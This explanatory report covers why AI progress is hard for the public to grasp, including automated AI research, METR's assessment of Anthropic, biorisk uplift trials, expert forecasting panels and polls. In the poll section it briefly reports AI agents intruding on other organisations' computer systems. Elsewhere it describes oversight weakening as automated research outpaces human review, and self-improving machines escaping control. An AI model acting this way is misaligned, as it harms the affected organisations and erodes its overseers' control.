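# Why the public and policymakers find AI progress hard to grasp, from automated AI research to biological risk

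## What are people being asked to understand?

Public understanding of AI progress means what people outside the AI industry, including policymakers, know and believe about how fast AI is improving. Most people know AI as a chatbot. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to produce, estimated that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI. But much of the recent improvement has been in work that few of those users see, such as software engineering, advanced mathematics and research on building new AI models.

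Two developments worry people who study catastrophic risks. AI systems have begun to do AI research, which could speed up AI progress. They have also become good enough at biology that several developers could not rule out the systems helping a novice make a biological weapon. A newcomer needs to know a few terms to follow either one.

### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. SWE-bench, a well-known programming benchmark, gives a model the code of an open-source program and a real bug report. The model has to write a fix that passes the program's tests, and its score is the percentage of bugs it fixes. *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* (Lovely, 2025) reported that the top score on one version of the test rose from 4.4% to about 72% in a year.

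*When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of how it uses AI to develop AI, reports that models have since saturated SWE-bench. This means that the top models all score so high that the benchmark no longer shows which is better. Researchers then have to write harder tasks, and anyone who had just learned what a SWE-bench score meant has to start again with an unfamiliar test.

A high score also doesn't show how much a model helps in an actual job. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that the benchmarks relevant to AI research mostly cover software engineering, and that nobody knows how directly the scores translate into faster work inside a real organisation. Other measures are meant to reflect real work more closely. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks their time horizon, which is roughly the length of task a model can finish, measured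 by how many hours a skilled person would need.

### Automated AI research

Automated AI research means using AI systems to do some or all of the work of developing better AI systems. That work is largely writing code, running experiments and choosing research directions, and AI is much better at some of these tasks than at others.

Automation is most advanced in writing code. Anthropic describes a routine software upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, the long computations that produce a model. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while a person would normally have needed two or three days. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase,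 though Anthropic warns that counting lines of code overstates the gain in productivity.

Running experiments means trying something, measuring the result and trying again. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible without breaking it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The task suits a machine because people have set the goal beforehand and timing the program shows whether an attempt worked.

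The evidence is weaker and more mixed on how well models choose research directions, which means deciding which questions deserve the effort. Anthropic collected 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked models what they would have done next. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the human's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. But because Anthropic had picked moments where the human had gone wrong, and another copy of Claude did the judging, the result is better evidence of improvement over time than of who has the better judgement. METR got a less favourable result when it asked models to design new evaluations of AI. Its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant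 model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research and development are becoming harder to measure as well as stronger.

Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI, and the improved systems do so faster. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Anthropic uses the phrase more narrowly, for an AI that can design and develop its own successor with no human help, and says "We are not there yet". The two usages cause confusion because the feedback loop can begin while people still choose the research directions. A company can therefore truthfully deny having built an AI that develops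 its own successor without help, even though AI is already speeding up its work.

### Biorisk and uplift

Biorisk is the risk that people will cause a large outbreak, by accident or on purpose. A laboratory worker might let a virus escape, or a terrorist group might release one. The debate about AI concerns what AI adds to this existing danger.

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with other resources alone, such as the internet. A chatbot that repeats a page from a textbook may sound alarming but provide no uplift, because the reader could have found the same information in the textbook.

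In 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial to measure uplift in a wet lab, where people handle real biological materials. It gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a set of hands-on tasks. Some could use AI models and the rest had only the internet. Overall, the two groups' success rates did not differ significantly. One interpretation was that the need for hands-on skill protects against misuse, because nobody can learn that skill from text.

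Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back through the participants' conversations with the models and found a second reason. The mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. This is some reason to expect more uplift from newer models, but it doesn't show that they provide it, because a beginner with correct advice still has to carry it out over eight weeks of lab work.

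### Where things stand in late 2026

The most detailed look at automated AI research so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica's summary, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data, staffing records and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The evidence that there is some acceleration is better than the evidence for any particular amount, because the estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times if one includes other companies' models.

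The number two matters because of a rule Anthropic set for itself. Twelve AI companies published or updated safety policies in 2025, and such policies often contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic has one for AI-driven acceleration, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains its two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, judged that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Earlier that week, Anthropic had been more cautious in its S-1, the filing a company makes before it sells shares to the public, saying only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

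An AI model can cross a warning threshold while the risk of it causing a catastrophe is still low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already passed the company's early warning threshold. Both can be true because the threshold is set to give warning before the risk becomes high.

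The evidence on biological risk is less settled. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices. Readers easily mistake this for the stronger finding that the models did provide such help. In October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reported his warning alongside tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which models answered biology questions better than before but still struggled to complete a DNA design task from start to finish.

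### Why bad advice is easier to picture

Suppose a chatbot gives someone the wrong dose for a painkiller. That person can see the answer, compare it with the packet and send a screenshot to a newspaper. Anyone can repeat the question at home. Lovely's example of a chatbot that could not count the letters in "strawberry" was more trivial, but errors like that also spread easily because people can see and check them.

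Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat METR's assessment. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could tell readers that evidence was missing and which conclusions depended on it, but the public and legislators still have to take the central finding partly on trust. A month earlier, Perrigo (2026) promised TIME readers only "a rare look" at such work in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, which covered another report on self-improving AI.

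The public learns about biological risk through measurements that take training to read. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) reviews the tests OpenAI published with its GPT-6.2 models. In one of them, a model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a given hypothesis, and OpenAI checks the estimates against 21 results that seven academics had not yet published. Using unpublished results is good practice because the model cannot have read the answers, but it also means outsiders cannot try the test themselves. A score on such a test is also several steps away from an outbreak, since someone would have to want to cause one, obtain materials and succeed in the lab. A separate review by Turner, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), examines how far such measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk.

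Nobody has traced a large outbreak to an AI model's help, and no AI system has designed its successor alone. Scams and fake intimate images, by contrast, have victims who can describe what happened to them. For risks that may come from future capabilities, the *International AI Safety Report* has to rely on modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory. It says this leaves governments with an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but the harm may come first if they wait for conclusive evidence.

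### Four meanings of "grasping AI progress"

People who complain that the public does not grasp AI progress may have any of four things in mind.

Worry about the pace of AI is a feeling that it is moving too fast. A pollster can ask about it in one question, and a person can feel it without being able to name an AI model.

Understanding current systems means knowing what AI can and cannot do today. For example, it writes most of the code at a leading AI company, but it did badly when METR asked it to design evaluations.

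Forecasting means predicting what AI will be able to do, and being right more often than someone who guesses at random or relies on habit.

People who understand the path to harm can explain the steps between a capability and a disaster. In automated AI research, one such path is the weakening of human oversight. Chan and colleagues describe how automated researchers could produce more code and decisions than people have time to check, while people lose the hands-on familiarity they would need to spot a mistake. Someone who understands this can explain why faster research might be dangerous even if every model's only goal is to be useful.

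Even among experts, knowledge of current AI systems and understanding of where AI could lead often don't go together. In 1965, before there were any AI systems worth knowing about, I. J. Good understood how a self-improving machine might escape its makers' control. Cotra and Salvaggio wrote about the same METR assessment within two weeks of each other, so both knew what it had found. Cotra argued that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Salvaggio called recursive self-improvement speculative and pointed out that the assessment appeared just as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. They disagree about the forecast, and more facts about today's models would not obviously settle the disagreement.

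Knowing about outbreaks does not settle the forecast either. In *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), which Portside reprinted from the public-health newsletter Your Local Epidemiologist, Katelyn Jetelina mentions a researcher who put the chance of human extinction by 2030 at over 10%. She asks whether the number is accurate, hype ahead of a share sale, or a distraction from AI's other problems. She says she does not know and that the truth is probably somewhere in the middle.

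Even daily use is a poor guide to what AI tools can do. In a randomised trial by METR (2025), software developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they used the AI tools of early 2025, yet they believed that AI was making them faster. The tools have improved a great deal since, but the developers misjudged their own speed and overrated AI as a result.

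## How far were public and expert expectations from what happened?

One way to test how well people understand AI progress is to record their predictions and compare them with what happens. The Forecasting Research Institute has done this since June 2025 through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. About once a month, it asks the same people for precise predictions, such as the score AI will reach on a certain benchmark by 2030. In mathematics, AI took little more than a year to pass the level experts had expected for 2030, and the public had expected an even lower level.

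### Who is on the panel

The 339 experts in the first three surveys of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the US public answered the same questions. The institute rewards accuracy, so panelists have a reason to give their true estimates.

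The experts who took part differed somewhat from the full group invited. Among participants, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement with many members who work on AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% of participants worked at a leading AI company, compared with 18% of those invited. When Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for these differences, the results barely changed.

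The public sample needs more caution because the institute first invited about 2,600 people who had worked hard on its earlier online studies, some of which lasted several weeks. It then recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people whose education ended with high school, because too few people from these groups had answered. It weighted the answers by age, gender, race, income, education and party to match the US population.

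Weighting can give older Republicans their proper share of the total, but those who enjoy long forecasting surveys may still differ from those who don't. Members of the public spent a median of 29 minutes on each survey, which included background information and past figures, so by the end they probably knew more about the subject than most Americans do. It is unclear how much this affects the results. Murphy and colleagues found that neither the more accurate nor the less accurate forecasters in the public sample consistently expected more progress.

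On most questions the experts expected faster progress than the public. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of data on AI, reports that the two groups' forecasts about AI capabilities agreed only 9% of the time. Where they differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. For example, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%. The highlights at the front of the chapter containing these forecasts mistakenly give the experts' figure as 80%.

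### The disputed scenario question

The first survey described three possible worlds at the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Even in the slow one, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), objected that the slowest option already assumed a great deal of progress. Someone who expected AI to stagnate had no option that matched their view, and the high starting point might have raised everyone's answers.

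One of the panel's authors replied that the question asked for the best match, so a person who expected stagnation could choose "slow". The author added that some panelists instead thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. The experts therefore disagreed about both what AI could do in 2025 and what it would do next.

The same post later pointed out an error in how the institute had reported the answers. Panelists had predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. The first version of the paper treated those shares as probabilities and said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a predicted share of the vote is different from a chance of winning, since someone who is certain that a candidate will get 55% of the vote thinks the candidate's chance of winning is 100%.

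The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the paper in December 2025 to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Comments under its launch announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, record the same change to the announcement. The correction doesn't affect the panel's forecasts of benchmark scores and dates, because those questions asked for the number directly.

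### The spring 2026 forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The survey asked about METR's time horizon at 80% success, which is the length of software task that a model completes four times out of five.

The median expert expected the time horizon to reach eight hours in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028, and the median member of the public in 2037. But the groups gave similar forecasts for the end of 2026, with experts expecting 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3.

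The record stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, while people were still answering, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and came within 24 minutes of the superforecasters'.

The public's two answers are hard to reconcile. The public expected the doubling from 1.5 hours to 3 to take about eight months, but expected the next one and a half or so doublings, from 3 hours to 8, to take roughly ten years. The experts' answers have a milder version of the same problem, since they expected one and a quarter doublings to take at least three years. This could be due to exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by repeated doubling, or to a belief that progress will soon stall. The near-term answers may agree partly because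 everyone had seen the same recent figures.

Some people may have given a late date because they thought the question was about whole jobs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that an eight-hour time horizon does not mean AI can do a day of a professional's normal work. The tasks are mostly software tasks with clear instructions, and a new hire with little background could attempt them. The experts seem to have distinguished such tasks from whole jobs, since they expected AI to do eight-hour tasks by 2030 but gave a median date of 2050 for AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work.

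The spring survey also repeated a question from nine months earlier about how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25.

### Coding and mathematics forecasts that AI overtook

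FrontierMath is a benchmark of math problems that might each take a PhD student several days. In 2025, the median expert on the panel predicted that AI would score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public predicted 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected AI to reach 90% by then.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared these forecasts with what happened. AI scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd, a member of the panel, had predicted only 32% for the end of 2026, even though he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030.

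The coding forecasts proved wrong even sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports predictions from November and December 2025 for the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the 2030 forecast. Todd gives a higher score, 53%, for the end of 2025.

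This miss was smaller than it sounds, though. A reader commented on the institute's post that the set had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points. The experts' forecast for 2026 amounted to about two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 got five. The best earlier models had solved one each. The experts underestimated AI, but three extra problems are weak evidence of how wrong they will be over five years.

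Todd's scoring of the time horizon is also slightly wrong. He writes that most people expected three hours by the end of 2026 and that AI reached this in April. According to the panel's figures, AI had reached the public's median forecast, but the experts' and superforecasters' medians were still slightly higher than the Mythos result. Todd had predicted six hours, and in October he thought that was on track.

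### Researchers and the unsolved problems

AI researchers were no better at predicting AI's progress in mathematics. Todd reports a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences. Their median estimate for when AI would solve an important open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 as the most important in the field, and mathematicians had solved only one of them.

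AI seems to have solved another problem in September 2026, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. He adds that AI had solved hundreds more open problems by October. If the September result holds, the researchers' median forecast was about 28 years too late. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the breakthrough, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI hype, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

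The panel's experts came closer. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 of them a similar question, about the probability that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The median answer was 60%, but a quarter of the experts put it above 81% and another quarter below 30%.

The public gave a higher probability than the experts did, according to the AI Index. If the Navier–Stokes result stands, the public had the better forecast on one of the most striking advances of 2026. This doesn't necessarily mean they understood AI better, because someone who doesn't know how hard these problems are has less reason to doubt that a machine will solve one.

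The exact year 2054 deserves little weight, because small changes in wording can move the results of such surveys by decades. In the 2023 edition of the researcher survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the median date by which machines could outperform humans at every task was 2047, but the median date by which they could fully automate every occupation was 2116, even though occupations consist of tasks.

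*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of researchers may also attract people who are optimistic about their own field. That bias would normally make their forecasts too early, so it can't explain why their forecasts for mathematics were far too late.

### Did everyone underestimate AI?

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, that experts did better, and that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. His ranking fits the revenue forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. The ranking fits the eight-hour question less well, because superforecasters gave an earlier date than experts.

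Some forecasts were about right. Most people expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees there has been none. Other forecasts predicted faster progress than has occurred. Events have moved at 70% to 90% of the speed projected in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which progress accelerates sharply.

Scoring forecasts early also biases the results. If someone predicts a benchmark score of 75% for 2030, a higher score in 2026 can prove the prediction too low, but nobody can prove it too high until 2030. Underestimates will therefore make up a larger share of the errors found in a 2026 review than in a review done after all the dates have passed.

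Forecasts for a single year that has since ended avoid this problem. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined forecasts from 421 people, most of whom had found the survey through a newsletter or social media account about AI. Half of them expected machines to be better and cheaper than workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for the top FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too high for a version of SWE-bench (88% against 80.9%) and too low for a set of cybersecurity tasks (62% against 82%).

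Forecasters were less accurate about events other than benchmark results. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. OpenAI also raised its rating of biological and similar risks sooner than they expected. But they overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

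People who follow AI closely can predict next year's benchmark scores reasonably well. We can't use that accuracy to judge who is right about the longer term, because the respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected them sooner.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, carried out an earlier analysis of predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus. It found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated other measures, such as the growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

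### Five polls on the pace of AI

Most Americans say AI is moving too fast, which may seem odd if the public expects slower progress than experts do. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026, by Fox News, CBS News, Quinnipiac University, AP-NORC and The Economist. Between 55% and 77% of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop.

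| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Respondents | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January 23–26 | 1,005 registered voters | Whether the use of AI is moving too quickly, too slowly or at the right pace | 59% too quickly |
| CBS News/YouGov | September 16–18 | 2,051 adults | What US companies should do about the speed of AI research and development | 43% slow down, 12% stop |
| Quinnipiac | September 24–27 | 1,202 adults | Whether US companies should stop or slow work on powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, carry on, or speed up | 47% slow down, 30% stop |
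| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | Whether AI technology in the US is developing too fast, not fast enough or at the right pace | 64% too fast |
| The Economist/YouGov | October 2–5 | 1,381 registered voters | Whether AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly | 71% too quickly |

CBS and Quinnipiac asked the most similar questions, about a week apart, but their results differed by 22 percentage points. Their margins of error were 2.5 and 3.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap, and the wording is a better explanation. Quinnipiac asked about "powerful" systems and described a pause that would last until someone could evaluate their safety. Unlike the CBS question, this gave people a reason to want a pause and a point at which it would end.

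Smaller differences may matter too. The Fox question was about the use of AI, which could make people think of a chatbot in a classroom more than a new model in a laboratory. The Economist's question mentioned only "too quickly" and "too slowly", though 21% still answered that the pace was about right.

The figure was 59% in January and 71% in October, but the pollsters asked different questions, so the five results can't show how much opinion changed. Some people may have changed their minds because of events between those months. AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' computer systems, and Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development.

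### How slow progress can still seem too fast

None of the five polls asked how fast AI is improving. People who call something too fast are comparing its speed with a limit they have in mind, such as how quickly companies can test new models or workers can retrain. A passenger who thinks a car is passing a school at 40 miles an hour when it is doing 60 has underestimated the speed, but is still right to want the driver to slow down.

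People who know how fast AI is advancing can also want it to slow down. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

Political loyalties also affect the answers. In the CBS poll, 68% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans wanted companies to slow down or stop. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. Party membership is a reasonable guide to how far someone trusts companies to manage without regulation, but not to how quickly models are improving.

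Whether people want AI to slow down also depends on how much they expect to benefit from it. Someone who thinks AI will do little for them expects to lose little from a delay, however fast they think it is progressing. But the polls and the forecasting panel had different participants, so we can't use them to work out how many Americans both expect slow progress and want it slower.

### Views of the benefits

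AI experts are much more optimistic about AI's effects than the public. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* compared the views of 5,410 US adults with those of 1,013 experts who had written papers for AI conferences or presented at them. Of the experts, 56% thought AI would have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Another 35% of the public expected a negative effect, 33% expected equally good and bad effects, and most of the rest were unsure.

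Experts and the public disagreed most about work. Pew found that 73% of experts, but 23% of the public, thought AI would improve how people do their jobs. Almost two-thirds of the public expected fewer jobs overall, compared with 39% of experts.

Pew asked these questions between August and October 2024. The 2026 AI Index repeats the results, so readers could easily mistake them for current opinion. The forecasting panel asked about AI's overall effect again in spring 2026, and 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public expected it to be positive. The public's figure is much higher than Pew's, but this may reflect the panel's unusually engaged volunteers, or the answer options, more than a change in opinion.

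The experts' own answers are evidence against explaining this gap by the public's lack of knowledge about AI. In Pew's survey, 63% of the male experts expected a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the female experts, and a difference in understanding is unlikely to explain that. The superforecasters on the panel were more optimistic than the AI experts, at 69.8%, though AI is not their field.

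People can be pessimistic about AI because they expect it to become very powerful, or optimistic because they think of it as a better search engine. Pew found that 40% of the public thought AI would probably be able to think for itself within 20 years, while 48% of experts thought this unlikely.

People can also become more hopeful and more worried about AI at the same time. The AI Index includes a 2025 survey by the polling company Ipsos of more than 23,000 adults in 30 countries. The share who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% to 59% in a year, while the share who said the products made them nervous rose to 52%. More than half also said they had a good understanding of what AI is, but Ipsos did not test their understanding.

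## Why are some AI advances noticed and others missed?

In January 2025 the journalist Garrison Lovely argued in TIME that AI progress had become invisible to most people. AI was improving quickly at graduate-level science and software engineering, which few people do, while anyone with a chatbot could still catch it making simple mistakes. By late 2026 most Americans were telling pollsters that AI was moving too fast. They had clearly noticed AI, but there is much less evidence that they had noticed the improvements Lovely described.

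### What Lovely saw in January 2025

Lovely was responding to a wave of articles claiming that AI had hit a wall. In November 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had suggested that simply making models bigger no longer brought proportional gains. On December 20, OpenAI announced o3, a model that set records on several of the hardest technical benchmarks. Many mainstream news sites didn't mention it in the following weeks, and their readers could still find headlines suggesting that AI was slowing down.

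One of his examples was a set of PhD-level science questions that are hard to answer with a search engine. In June 2023 the best model barely beat random guessing on the hardest of them. In September 2024 OpenAI's o1 outscored human experts, and o3 did better still three months later. Someone using a chatbot to plan dinner would not have noticed this progress, because the old model could already suggest meals.

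Lovely thought the remaining errors mattered politically because policymakers and the public could easily dismiss a chatbot's progress in specialised work if users kept seeing it invent facts or fail at basic reasoning.

Most of his numbers are now out of date. He cited Google's chief executive as saying that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, a much smaller share than at Anthropic by 2026. He also cited a METR test in which AI agents beat human experts at two hours of machine-learning work but lost to the median engineer on longer work. TIME later removed his reference to a paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, which MIT has since retracted. People who follow AI closely can also be too quick to believe evidence of progress.

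### How the argument holds up in 2026

The public no longer seems to think that AI has stalled. TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development* reports a May 2026 poll in which 51% of Americans said AI was moving faster than they had expected. Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at Pew, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that even in 2025, more of the public thought people were making AI a smaller deal than it really is (36%) than a bigger one (21%).

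But people don't feel that they know more about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 47% of Americans thought they knew a great deal or a good amount about it in April 2025 and 45% in March 2026, though AI had improved a lot in between.

Pew's longest-running question on AI fits Lovely's argument better. Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that the share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT and anyone could try it. It has since stayed between 50% and 52%, while AI passed human experts on science questions and approached the maximum score on one programming benchmark after another. The question is about feelings, though, and the answers wouldn't change if people who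 were already more concerned than excited in 2023 had become more worried since.

Many people think about AI through their own work. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, said he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. He can worry about that without knowing any benchmark scores, but he may not know that AI is speeding up AI research, which could affect how soon such trucks arrive.

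Experts can also misjudge how familiar the public is with AI. Yam said that nearly 80% of AI experts thought people in the US interacted with AI almost constantly or several times a day, but only 27% of US adults said they did. Some of this gap may come from people using AI without realising it, for example in a search engine or a shopping site. An expert who thinks people use AI all day may also assume that they have seen what it can do.

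### Judging a model by a few answers

Most people judge an AI model by the handful of things they have asked it. Judging other people this way works fairly well. A person who can't count the letters in "strawberry" is probably not good at physics, and a person who can do college physics can surely do school arithmetic. But AI models can fail at the easy task and succeed at the hard one, so people who judge them this way can underestimate or overestimate them.

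*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how people make these inferences. Participants first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks in subjects such as mathematics, literature and law. With most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, the changes were regular enough for a computer to predict from the text of the questions.

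Vafa and his colleagues also showed how a better model can do worse in practice. They define a model's performance in use as

Σ h(x|f) · t(x, f(x))

where h(x|f) is the share of a person's questions to model f that are question x, and t is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An ordinary benchmark fixes the questions in advance, so a model that knows more always scores at least as well. In real life people choose the questions, and their choice depends on what they think the model can do.

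Suppose two models always get arithmetic right. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. People who try the first model soon learn to give it only arithmetic, and every answer they get is correct. People who see the second model solve a multivariable problem may assume it can do the simpler kind too. If they give it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, a third of its answers will be wrong, even though it can do everything the first model can.

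The survey data suggested that where mistakes had serious consequences, larger models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would choose to give them, because a short interaction had made people overconfident. These models are now old, and the participants were making predictions in a survey rather than relying on a model at work. But the result counts against the view that using a chatbot mainly leads people to underrate AI, since a few good answers can make them overrate it.

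People may also be slow to correct the assumption that a model good at one thing is good at others. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reported an experiment in which people expected an AI's different abilities to go together even after seeing evidence to the contrary. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research showing both too little and too much reliance on AI. In experiments from 2015, people became especially reluctant to rely on a forecasting algorithm after watching it work, even if they had seen it beat a human. In a 2026 study, unreliable AI advice made people three times less accurate and twice as confident.

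An impression can also be accurate but out of date. Someone who caught a free chatbot inventing a source in 2024 and never went back is right about that model, but it is no longer among the best. People who pay for the newest models may have a very different impression of AI in the same year.

### The failures that users think of

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, studied which AI failures come to mind. In August 2025 they surveyed 960 people in the US about a fictional chatbot called Waso. Each participant got one of 24 scenarios, many adapted from real incidents, which together covered 12 kinds of failure. About half read only what someone was using Waso for, such as finding a recipe for a friend with a nut allergy, and suggested what could go wrong. The rest also read what did go wrong, and judged how likely this was in real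 life.

When people had to think of a failure themselves, 27.8% of answers described poor or unsatisfying output and 26.7% described false information. A user can notice both by reading the chatbot's answer. Few people mentioned malicious use or how the company collected the chatbot's training data. People who didn't use AI brought up data collection more often than users did, and one non-user called generative AI "built on the theft of intellectual properties".

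Few answers mentioned malicious use, partly because most scenarios asked participants to imagine themselves using Waso, and people seldom imagine themselves as the criminal. But participants found misuse easy to believe when they read a description of it. Everyone who read about students getting Waso to write their essays rated this very likely, while only one person gave that rating to a scenario in which Waso replied with gibberish. Only about 20 people saw each version of a scenario, but participants in general rated failures caused by how people use AI as more likely than other kinds. Li and colleagues suggest that people may have learned about such failures from the news.

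The study's participants were unusually familiar with AI. Of them, 93% used generative AI and 85% used ChatGPT, while a Pew survey found that 34% of US adults had used ChatGPT. None of the scenarios involved AI research or biological weapons. The study is good evidence that regular users think first of errors they can see in an answer, but it doesn't show how many know about risks that never appear in answers.

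### Heavy users, light users and non-users

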